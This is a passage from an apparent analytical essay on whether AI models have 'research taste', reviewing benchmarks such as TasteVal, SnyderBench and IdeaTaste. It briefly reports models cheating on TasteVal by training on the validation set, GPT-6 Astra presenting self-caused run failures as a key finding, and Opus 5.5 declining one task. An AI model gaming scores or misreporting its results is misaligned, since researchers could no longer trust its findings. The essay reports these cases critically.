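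Agents also have to avoid duplicating each other's work, which is difficult when they are copies of one model with the same biases. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, suggests that quantum mechanics might have developed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with one Einstein and one Bohr. In the bell-curve example, if half of the variation in the value of the agents' ideas comes from strengths and blind spots that all the copies share, the best of 1,000 ideas is only as far above average as the best of about 60 independent ones.

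New copies of an AI system need no training period, and they can share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time improvement in how well research can be divided among workers. After that, progress would depend partly on *parallelization technology*, the tools that let more researchers work usefully at once, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. If these tools improve at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, they won't hold progress back. If they improve more slowly, progress could still accelerate, but later. If they improve slowly enough, automation might raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

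Nobody knows which of these cases applies to AI research. Trammell proposes giving the NanoGPT problem to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed period, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

Evidence from inside one company suggests that the limit may not be close. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's investigation of Anthropic found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with no visible bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check this very well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). People also still direct the research at Anthropic, so the finding doesn't show that large numbers of agents would manage without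 good direction.

### Where search can stand in for taste

Search can do most of the experiment selection for kernels and other software that a company can test under the conditions where it will run. Each trial takes few resources, the measurements have little noise, and the results don't have to carry over to a different scale. AlphaEvolve's best results on Google's own systems came from problems of this kind. For similar reasons, Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and the software that lets a model act as an agent, although a good score on a set of test prompts is a less reliable guide than a kernel's running time.

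Tuning a small model is nearly as suitable, provided there are enough reruns to separate real gains from luck. But the best settings may be of little use on any other model, which is a problem if a company is using small models to learn about large ones rather than trying to improve the small models themselves.

Search is a poor substitute for taste in choosing training methods and network designs for frontier models. Cunningham and Shetty think agents will find pre-training (the long first stage of a language model's training) relatively hard to improve, because feedback is slow and expensive. Small trials can eliminate many bad ideas, as random searches did within well-designed search spaces in the late 2010s. But someone has to decide which small-trial results to trust, and which of the remaining ideas to test in a run that may cost millions of dollars.

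If a company can afford four such runs a year and picks them at random from the bell curve, its best result will average about one standard deviation above the mean. If it instead runs the four favourites of a judge with a correlation of 0.5, its best result will average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Matching that with random picks would take more than 60 runs, or over 15 years at four a year. This is a strong argument for using some kind of judge, whether a person, an outcome predictor or a general AI researcher.

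## Choosing experiments when the goal is scored: what general models can do

A company that can afford only a few large runs needs a person or a system to choose them, and a general language model is the easiest judge to obtain. TasteVal is the most direct test so far of how well such models choose experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn keep its eight tasks secret so that no model can have seen the answers in training, and the nine-language web-text problem is a separate, published sample. The tasks include choosing training data, training and fine-tuning language models, modelling human preferences and making models resist prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. Each task has a numerical score, and the best possible score is far above what an expert reaches, so models can overtake people and still have room to improve.

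### Taste without the coding

The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in ordinary language. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs it on one NVIDIA H100 GPU and reports the results. On the sample task, the Researcher might begin by asking for a model trained on equal shares of all nine languages. It can watch the training curves and cancel a run, but it can't write code or see the coding agent's code. If a description leaves out something important, the coding agent doesn't fill the gap. It marks the experiment as failed and explains what was missing.

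The Researcher sees a validation score after each submission, but the final result comes from a test set it never sees. It has 40 hours of GPU time within an overall limit of 120 hours, and thinking uses none of the GPU time.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field, then worked with the same budgets and coding agent, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This standard is demanding because it compares a model's average run with the best of about three human runs. However, the experts had to get used to an unfamiliar way of working. A monitoring model rejected between five and six of their proposals per run, mostly for missing details,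 compared with about one in every two runs for Claude Opus 5.5. These rejections used no GPU time and became much rarer as the experts gained practice.

One researcher Owen interviewed in 2024 thought that writing the code yourself is part of doing good research. If so, a Researcher that doesn't write the code should do worse. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by having Opus 4.8 do both jobs, and it performed about as well as when it delegated the code. The uncertainty is wide enough to hide a sizeable difference, but there is no sign that models do much worse when they delegate. Working alone, Opus 4.8 carried out about three times as many training runs, with no measurable benefit.

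### Results against the experts

TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the best expert's GPU hours divided by the GPU hours a model needs to reach the same score. Two runs rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of whichever did worse. For example, if a model finishes its 40 GPU hours with a score that the expert passed after 4, its multiplier is 4/40, or 0.1.

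This comparison is uninformative for models far below or above the expert's level. A very weak model may finish below the expert's first submission, and a very strong one gets credit only for how quickly it passed the expert's best score, however far beyond it went. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then use models in between to convert those results to the expert scale.

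The evaluation covered 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six runs per task. The last column of this table shows final scores regardless of compute, where 0 is the score of a weak starting solution and 1 is that of the best expert.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 |
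| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model whose interval is entirely above 1 in the standard set-up. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 declined one of the tasks, but excluding that task for all models barely changes its result.

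An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including GPU time, compared with $9,123 for an average expert run. On the four tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn plot progress against money, Opus 5.5 consistently beat the experts at lower cost. METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people catch up with an agent, therefore has no clear value on those tasks. In METR's July test on the NanoGPT speedrun, however, people caught up at $3,300 or less.

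Better models explain part of that difference. But dozens of contributors had already spent nearly two years improving the speedrun program, while nobody had worked on the TasteVal tasks before. Many easy improvements to those tasks therefore remained, which correspond to the apples on the low branches in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model. This makes TasteVal better evidence about new problems than about ones that a field has already worked on extensively.

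### Why compute savings grew faster than scores

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before. Takeoff models become much more explosive when forecasters include this acceleration. Final scores, however, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no significant change in pace.

Both trends can hold because an expert's first few hours on a task produce much more improvement than the last few. The multipliers in the table imply that the best experts typically passed o1's final score about 3 hours into their 40 and GPT-5's after about 5, then needed roughly 35 more hours to double GPT-5's score. The models' final score more than doubled from o1 to GPT-5, but this gain matched only about two extra hours of expert work. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.8, the score slightly less than doubled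 and the multiplier rose sevenfold.

Suppose that near the expert's level the score grows as a power of compute, $s \propto c^k$, and that better taste has the same effect as more compute. The score then grows $k$ times as fast as the multiplier on a logarithmic scale, so

$$k = \frac{3.0}{14.6} \approx 0.2.$$

Doubling the multiplier raises the final score by a factor of $2^{0.2}$, or about 15%.

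The break in December 2025 therefore probably reflects where models were on the experts' curve as well as any change in the models. The saved hours are still real and matter to a company short of compute, although the last hours of a project improve the result least. But the size of the acceleration depends on how flat the curve is where the comparison is made. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated for shorter budgets, the recent doubling time lengthened, though it stayed within the original interval for budgets of at least 10 hours. Leaving out the two newest models hardly changed the doubling time.

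### How models spend their 40 hours

Older models such as o1 often found one valid solution and then spent the remaining time tuning its hyperparameters. Newer models make better use of late results. Fable 5.1 improved on its chosen solution after the first 30 hours in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5.

Thinking more between experiments also helps. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 at its low reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn also made a version that had to generate 200,000 tokens of thought and notes before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. It was about 1.4 times as efficient with compute as the ordinary maximum setting, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement, and it cost 53% more. This version commonly wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result and listed conditions for stopping a run. It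 also searched the literature more widely and cancelled nearly three times as many experiments.

Models have improved slowly at predicting results, however. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the history of a run and the description of its next experiment, and asked them to predict the validation score, for 1,173 experiments in all. They divided each error by the typical change between consecutive scores in that run. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an average error of about 0.21, because training and scoring vary randomly. The best models have closed half of the gap between those two errors, and errors have been falling by only about 0.05 a year. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

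Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5 the compute multiplier rose about 19-fold, so better forecasting of scores can hardly explain most of the rise. This is evidence against the idea that an outcome predictor could handle all of experiment selection, but only weak evidence, because a Researcher mostly needs to know which of two experiments will do better, and a forecaster can get both scores wrong and still rank them correctly.

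Models are still worse than the experts at judging whether a result is more than noise. Suppose a new spam filter lowers a model's error by 0.006. If two identical runs with different random seeds often differ by 0.01, one run is almost no evidence about the filter. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this run-to-run spread in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. Similar carelessness produced the false gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on the speedrun.

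The experts also tended to change one thing at a time. They proposed about 49 experiments per run and cancelled five, while Fable 5.1 proposed 24 and cancelled fewer than one. Fable 5.1 often bundled several training runs into one experiment, which makes it harder to drop a bad idea halfway through.

Opus 5.5 beat the experts overall even though they were better at interpreting results, so its advantage must come from having better ideas about what to try or from trying them in a better order. Its weakness with noise is also easy to fix. A short program could require three seeds before anyone accepts an improvement, and this part of interpretation would then need no general intelligence.

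### No inventions, by models or experts

Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model with web access classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted. A *tuned* solution follows an existing recipe, a *composed* one combines published parts, a *modified* one changes the structure of at least one part, and an *invented* one contains a structural part that does not exist in the literature. Runs with a multiplier below 0.5 mostly produced tuned solutions, and better runs mostly produced composed ones. None of the 540 was invented, and a search through about 1,600 experiments from the best runs, including failed and rejected experiments, found no inventions either.

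The experts didn't invent anything either, so this result doesn't show that AI lacks an ability people have. Of the experts' solutions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Forty hours on one GPU may be too little for an invention to succeed, since a good combination of known methods is less risky. TasteVal shows that models can choose well among known ideas, but it doesn't compare models with people at finding new ones.

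In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested invention more directly by asking whether recent models could come up with a training technique as good as one in a paper the models had never seen. The paper's technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of its performance gain, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

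This is a single technique, and a published success is a hard target because nobody wrote up the failed human attempts. A fair human comparison would give other researchers the same problem and budget, and most of them might fall short too. Even so, 15% is far from the results on TasteVal even though this problem also had a measurable goal, so having a score to aim for does not make every research problem easy for general models.

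### Is it taste or metric optimization?

Many researchers would object to calling any of this taste, because every TasteVal task supplies a number for the Researcher to improve. On this view, the benchmark measures skill at optimizing a metric, and taste is the judgment needed when there is no metric to optimize. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) uses the phrase "number-go-up tasks" for problems with a numerical, easily checked result, and points to TasteVal as one of the benchmarks for automating AI research. frmsaul argues that people still have to decide which metrics are worth maximizing, and that some problems are hard to turn into metrics.

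The objection is right about problem choice, which TasteVal leaves out. But with only 40 hours of compute, a Researcher still has to decide which question to spend the next hour on, and that is experiment selection. Models differ greatly in how well they do it. GPT-4 and Opus 5.5 had the same score to improve and the same programmer, but their multipliers differ by a factor of more than 70.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how much the skill depends on seeing the score. They rewrote four tasks so that the Researcher was told a hidden score existed but had no validation set and no description of how the scoring worked. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts used for comparison could see the score, so the lower figures also understate how well the models would do against experts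 working under the same conditions.

Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a portion of its training data that it had set aside, and the results often predicted the real score badly. Building a substitute for an unknown measure is a step towards working without a given score, but a small one, because somebody had already decided that the task was worth doing and that success would be measured by a single number.

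A system may also raise its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Models sometimes cheated on TasteVal, most often by training on the validation set, but an audit found no cheating in the final submissions of the four leading models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers evidence from another kind of scored problem. Chen and colleagues built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had each one train a model to reduce one of ten failures, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Public benchmarks supplied the scores. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the automated researchers had not optimized, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so the gains were not limited to the optimized scores.

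Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and these methods did worse than the best automated ones. Starting the automated researchers from the human ideas instead of their own did not improve their results. This is evidence against the view that a few people can usefully direct the choice of experiments, at least where the score measures the goal well. However, eight hours is a short time for a person, and the comparison uses the best of the automated methods. People had also made most of the choices about what to work on by picking the ten failures and the benchmarks.

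Jaffe and Sherburn give further reasons for caution. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes and has little noise, and the tasks use one GPU, far less than a frontier project. They rate the tasks at an average of 7.5 on METR's 16-point messiness scale, about twice the figure for METR's earlier time-horizon tasks. But the tasks lack some kinds of messiness that matter a great deal in frontier research, including unclear feedback and the need to coordinate with others. They also suspect that progress so far has come from shallow and moderate improvements and could slow once it requires new ideas.

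Other features probably make the models look worse than they are. Jaffe and Sherburn did little to tune the set-up, and Opus 5.5 spent a thirtieth as much money as the experts. AI companies may not yet be training models specifically for taste. If they aren't, the trend comes from general progress and could steepen when they start.

### The missing comparison with narrow systems

All 20 models in TasteVal are general-purpose language models, so their progress can't show whether this kind of taste requires generality. Their taste could have improved alongside their general abilities without depending on them. The closest things to a narrow system in TasteVal were the simple rules in the prediction test, such as repeating the last score.

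*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It uses Andrej Karpathy's set-up for automated research, where the goal is to improve the training of a small language model in five-minute trials. Every method got 24 hours of GPU time and three attempts. The narrow optimizers could adjust 14 settings already in the training program, such as learning rates and the number of layers. One, TPE, estimates which settings the good trials have in common and proposes more like them. Another, CMA-ES, keeps a group of candidate settings and shifts it towards those that gave better results.

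| Method | What it could change | Prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | Nothing | 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5-27B suggesting settings | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random choice | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the code | The whole program | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES with help from Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

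TPE and Opus 4.6 had three attempts each, and their results are too close to show which is better. So a narrow optimizer with no knowledge of language models matched a strong general model of early 2026 on a real, if small, training problem. The language models that suggested settings had trouble keeping track of earlier results. Two methods built on the mid-sized Qwen model ran out of memory on 48% and 61% of trials, about as often as random choice did, even though the model was given a record of every earlier failure. TPE ran out of memory on 11% of trials.

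The best result came from combining CMA-ES with Opus 4.6. CMA-ES ran the search, and on 30% of trials it passed Opus a summary of what it had learned. On those trials, Opus nearly always replaced the settings CMA-ES proposed with its own. A tiny language model in the same role did about as well as TPE. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models work best as a complement to classical optimizers.

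This comparison favors the narrow systems in two ways. First, TPE started with a good deal of human taste, because Karpathy had already decided which settings to name in the program, and Ferreira and colleagues chose the ranges by hand. Second, Opus 4.6 is dated. Its multiplier on TasteVal is 0.40, and Opus 5.5's is nearly six times as high. Nobody knows whether TPE would match the newer model, or how it would do on a problem like the web-text task, where most of the useful changes are not changes to settings.

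General models have a clearer advantage in a larger design space. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, let Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro design networks to detect collisions in dashcam video from 108,000 combinations of components and training settings. After 50 experiments, the agents' best design had an average precision (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random choice. The choice of network design explained 94% of the variation in results, and the numerical settings only 6%. Broad knowledge helps in choosing a network design. A model trained on text about computer vision can predict, correctly in this case, that features learned from video will suit the problem better than features learned from still images.

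Random choice is a weak baseline, however, and Li never let a narrow optimizer search the full space. TPE could pick only from experiments the agents had already proposed. It did slightly better than the agents, and so did picking at random from the same pool. Both methods had a large advantage, because the pool included designs the agents had reached only after learning from earlier ones. Still, the result suggests that the agents contributed more by proposing good candidates than by deciding which to run first.

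A proper comparison would separate those two jobs and test narrow systems on TasteVal itself, with the same coding agent and the same 40 hours. One entrant would be an optimizer such as TPE, searching a space an expert had defined in advance. The organizers would have to record how long the expert took, because defining the space uses taste. Four other entrants would combine either GPT-5 or Opus 5.5, which would propose 15 experiments at each step, with either Opus 5.5 or a narrow outcome predictor, which would pick one. The predictor should be built from narrow data as well as used for a narrow purpose, for instance a statistical model fitted to thousands of scored experiments from other tasks.

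If the predictor did as well as Opus 5.5 with both sets of candidates, experiment selection in the strict sense would not need a general model. If it matched Opus 5.5 only when Opus 5.5 had written the candidates, broad knowledge would be needed to propose experiments but not to rank them. If it did much worse with both sets, the case for generality would be much stronger than it is now, although a better predictor might still close the gap. Repeating the test with the score hidden would be harder for the narrow systems, because someone would first have to build a measure for them to optimize.

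Eight tasks would probably be enough to detect a large difference, because all the systems would attempt the same tasks, and much of TasteVal's uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the set. If each attempt cost as much as an Opus 5.5 run, six attempts by each of five systems on every task would cost less than $70,000, about a third of what the expert attempts cost. Training the predictor would cost extra, and collecting enough past experiments for it might be the most expensive part.

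## Choosing problems and directions when nothing gives a score

A narrow optimizer needs a space to search and a number to improve, and a team deciding what to work on next year has neither. The team might build a better small model for nine languages, look for ways to make a large model more honest, or study why models learn so slowly from a few examples. Nobody can list all the options in advance, and honesty and fluency in Zulu have no common unit of comparison. Anyone who told an optimizer what to vary and what to measure would already have made most of the decision.

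The team could use a substitute score such as expected citations, as the citation-trained judges do, but someone would still have to decide that citations are what the team wants.

General models can at least attempt the task, because anyone can describe three projects to a language model and ask which is best, but grading the answer is difficult. TasteVal's hidden-score variant avoids this difficulty because its organizers still had a score. People who test problem choice itself have to grade answers by expert opinion, what researchers did next, how a project turned out, or comparison with published work.

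### Agreement with experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as why defences against malicious prompts do well in tests but fail in use. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

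Before the discussions, researchers agreed with members of the other pair about which proposal was better 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Afterwards they agreed 49% of the time, so discussion by itself didn't help. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the cases in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above another. That left 92 pairs of proposals, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice on 77% of them.

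Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, with 60% accuracy on 92 pairs, and most of the others were close to chance. Its result is probably more than luck, even though the best of 19 models guessing independently would also be expected to score about 60%. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it improved in much the same way when it scored one proposal at a time.

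Some of the shortfall comes from a bias that would be easy to correct. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

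Agreement with experts is a flawed measure because the experts may be wrong. A model that correctly judged a popular technique to be a dead end would lose marks. The filtering also removed the hard decisions. Researchers in the full collection agreed about as often as chance would predict, so most pairs had no consensus for a model to match. The 77% shows that researchers can recognize a large difference in quality, which is much easier than agreeing on what a laboratory should do next year.

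Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports on a much larger set of opinions, from 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science who rated AI-generated ideas derived from their own papers. Leading models agreed only weakly with these ratings. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the ratings did up to 27% better and closed the gap with human peer reviewers' consistency. So a narrow predictor can learn to predict experts' preferences better than a stronger general model without that training. But the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, and they cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. A predictor that imitates them well will presumably share those preferences.

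### What researchers did next

A model's choice can also be graded against the direction that researchers themselves recommended. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built 80 pairs from 19 recent machine-learning papers. Each pair contained a direction from the paper's own section on future work and a plausible one from a similar paper. They tested eight models, all older than the current leaders, on each pair in both orders. The models chose the paper's own direction both times in 45% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing.

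A rule that always picked the option closer in content to the paper would have matched the authors on 80% of the pairs. If such a rule beats every model, a high score on this test is poor evidence of taste. Trehan and Chopra describe the results as a profile of what models prefer, and don't treat the authors' choice as correct. When models disagreed with the authors, they often favoured scaling a method up or testing how widely it applied.

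In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with whole research communities. They had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature of four areas of AI up to the end of 2025, then compared the proposals with papers that appeared between January and August 2026. Another language model divided each idea into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A part of a human paper counted as matched if one of the proposals most similar to that paper shared it, and parts that papers rarely have in common got more weight. For a human baseline, they used the same measure to compare the 2026 papers with one another.

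The proposals averaged 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on cited literature. The models often arrived at the same problems and motivations as human researchers, but rarely at the same approaches or plans. Having the models write up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap, so on this measure at least, writing more didn't substitute for better judgement.

The comparison favours people in one respect, because researchers writing in 2026 could read each other's work and react to the year's events, while the models had to work from literature that ended in 2025. When agents could see one another's proposals, Llama 4 Scout, an open model from April 2025, reached 44% of the human level on ideas in machine-learning systems, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from July 2026, reached 17%. It seems unlikely that models' taste got so much worse in 15 months, so the measure probably also picks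 up something else, such as how generic a proposal is. Neither model was the strongest its developer offered, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models.

A proposal that matches no human paper might still be a good idea that everybody missed. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review AI proposals and human papers without telling them which were which. The proposals fell furthest behind the papers on expected chance of success, and those that matched no human paper did worst. This is better evidence of weak taste than the matching scores, although the papers had an advantage here too, because the researchers had already run the experiments and could drop any idea that failed.

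*PreScience* (2026), a benchmark from the American AI research institute Ai2, suggests that a company running many copies of one model would get increasingly similar research ideas. Ai2 simulated a year of AI research. Each simulated paper differed from earlier work about as much as a real one did, but the papers grew more similar to each other. The simulated research teams and reading lists were more varied than the real ones, so the narrowing came from the language model's ideas. Highly cited papers were the hardest to forecast. *TastyBench* (2025) also found that leading models did poorly at ranking 38 reinforcement learning papers by how quickly they gathered citations.

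### Judging next steps with hindsight

Much of research is deciding what to do next in an investigation already under way. Anthropic collected 129 such moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026. In each session, someone was working on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and took a detour. Anthropic showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

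These figures don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that this 20% holds for Mythos Preview, and that every decision belongs to one of the two groups. If $w$ is the share of decisions in which the researcher chooses poorly, the model wins

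$$0.64\,w + 0.20\,(1 - w)$$

of all comparisons. That is more than half only if $w$ is above 68%, and few researchers go wrong at two decisions out of three.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models faced the same moments and were released about five months apart. But judging the choices in hindsight is uneven, because it shows where the researcher's choice led but not where the model's would have led. A sensible choice can also turn out badly. Someone had already chosen the problem before the session began, so the test is closer to experiment selection than to problem choice.

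### Comparison with published work

SnyderBench, a benchmark from political economy, separates the choice of a question from the design of a study to answer it. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model read summaries of 22 papers by the political scientist Jim Snyder, then wrote 15 proposals. PhD candidates and language models compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing who wrote each one.

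When the graders judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, GPT-4 won 9% of the time. Almost all the frontier models released since January 2026 have done better than Snyder's papers. The newer models look for natural experiments, in which an outside event affects one group of people but not a similar group. Earlier models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which makes it hard to separate the policy's effect from the effects of other differences between the states.

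The newest models still mostly lost when the graders judged which study would teach more about an important question, but the human graders did not consistently agree with one another. An average preference for Snyder's questions can be real even when graders disagree, but it gives a model little guidance. Hall and Myers suggest that question quality may not be a meaningful concept in a field like politics, or that people may value a question partly because a person asked it.

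Published work is also a very selective standard. Snyder's highly cited papers address the most successful questions of a long career, and nobody graded the questions he considered and dropped. The selection favours the models on design, because many of the papers are decades old and methods have improved since.

Agents may also choose better in some parts of a field than in others. In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) examined 981 economics papers by AI agents and 41 by people, ranked by a language model in a tournament. The AI papers ranked higher when they resembled a large amount of existing work, but Zampa found no such link among the human papers. Agents may do best on familiar problems, or the language model that ranked the papers may prefer familiar topics. The 41 human papers are also too few to rule out the same pattern in human work.

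### Agents that set their own priorities

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven new papers on language processing and let them decide what to test. The models proposed 415 small experiments in sets of five and ranked the experiments within each set, and other agents then tried to run them all. A panel of models judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. An agent's top choice was the panel's favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. The experiment the agent had written down first was the favourite about as often as its top choice. Models made every judgement and no people attempted the task, so human researchers might have ranked the experiments no better.

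Epoch AI has judged models by the standards it applies to its own staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that models produced promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard. That standard is one organization's and covers a mixture of skills, but catching a false finding like the one in the pilot would matter at any organization.

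### Why the results differ

According to SnyderBench, models are good at designing studies and worse at asking questions. IdeaTaste and Epoch AI's test seem to show the reverse, with models proposing reasonable directions but weak plans. The results differ partly because IdeaTaste gives credit for a plan only if a human paper has a similar one, while a SnyderBench design only has to be convincing. If there are 20 good ways to study a problem, a model can easily pick one that nobody else used. The bar for questions also differs, since finding a direction that hundreds of people are working on is much easier than asking a question as important as Snyder's best.

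The models in SnyderBench had also seen 22 examples of the kind of study required, and the field had well-established ideas about what makes such a study convincing, so the design task came close to having a score. Whichever part of taste is involved, general models seem to do best where a field has agreed on a standard and worst where experts disagree. Where experts disagree, a low mark may mean that the model has poor judgement or that there is no right answer.

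Nearly all these tests use human opinions or human choices as the standard, so they can more easily show that models differ from people than that models choose worse. A direct test would let people and models each choose problems, have the same agents work on both sets and compare the results. Luck affects how projects turn out, so the test would need many of them. Suppose the value of projects varies as much as citations did among the physicists whom Sinatra and colleagues studied, and that the better chooser's projects are typically worth 1.5 times as much. The test would then need about 110 projects on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Someone would also have to judge the value of each result.

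Until someone runs such a test, there is no good evidence that general models choose problems as well as capable researchers do, though some evidence suggests the models are getting better at the smaller decisions within a project.

### Whether a few people could choose the problems

Companies can leave problem choice to people, and mostly do now. Kanke cites an early 2026 METR assessment of four frontier companies, which found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas.

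*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a large trial of this arrangement. People in 35 laboratories set the topics and budgets, and over twelve weeks 936 agents wrote 936 studies, about 27 per laboratory. The people were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit the papers. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026), the agents' research was rigorous but still needed human guidance. So a few people can set work for many agents. But the agents ran on general models, so the trial is better evidence that people can work this way with general assistants than with narrow tools.

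A few people might be enough to choose problems, because problems are chosen far less often than experiments. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. Suppose it takes 5% of researchers' time, and each problem still needs as much human attention as before. If the company gets through problems five times as fast, the speedup Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed for human-led teams of superhuman coders, direction-setting will take 25% of researchers' time. At 20 times the original speed, it will take all their time, and people will be the bottleneck. With a starting share of 9%, that happens at about 11 times the original speed, and with 1%, at 100 times.

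The size of each project matters as well. In the AI safety project that Anthropic describes, agents spent 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute on one problem. For a company with a fixed budget for experiments, the number of people it needs is

$$\frac{\text{weekly budget}}{\text{compute cost per project}} \times \frac{\text{human hours per project}}{40}.$$

The table assumes a budget of $20 million a week, or about a billion dollars a year. The figures are illustrative, except for the $18,000.

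| Compute cost per project | Projects started each week | People needed at 40 hours per project | People needed at 4 hours per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18,000 | 1,111 | 1,111 | 111 |
| $100,000 | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| $1 million | 20 | 20 | 2 |

A company that runs a few large projects could therefore manage with a few people for a long time, and limited experiment compute helps keep that number down. If experiments instead became three times cheaper each year and the company used the savings to start more projects, the 20 people in the bottom row would have to grow to 180 within two years. If it used the savings to make each project bigger, 20 would still be enough.

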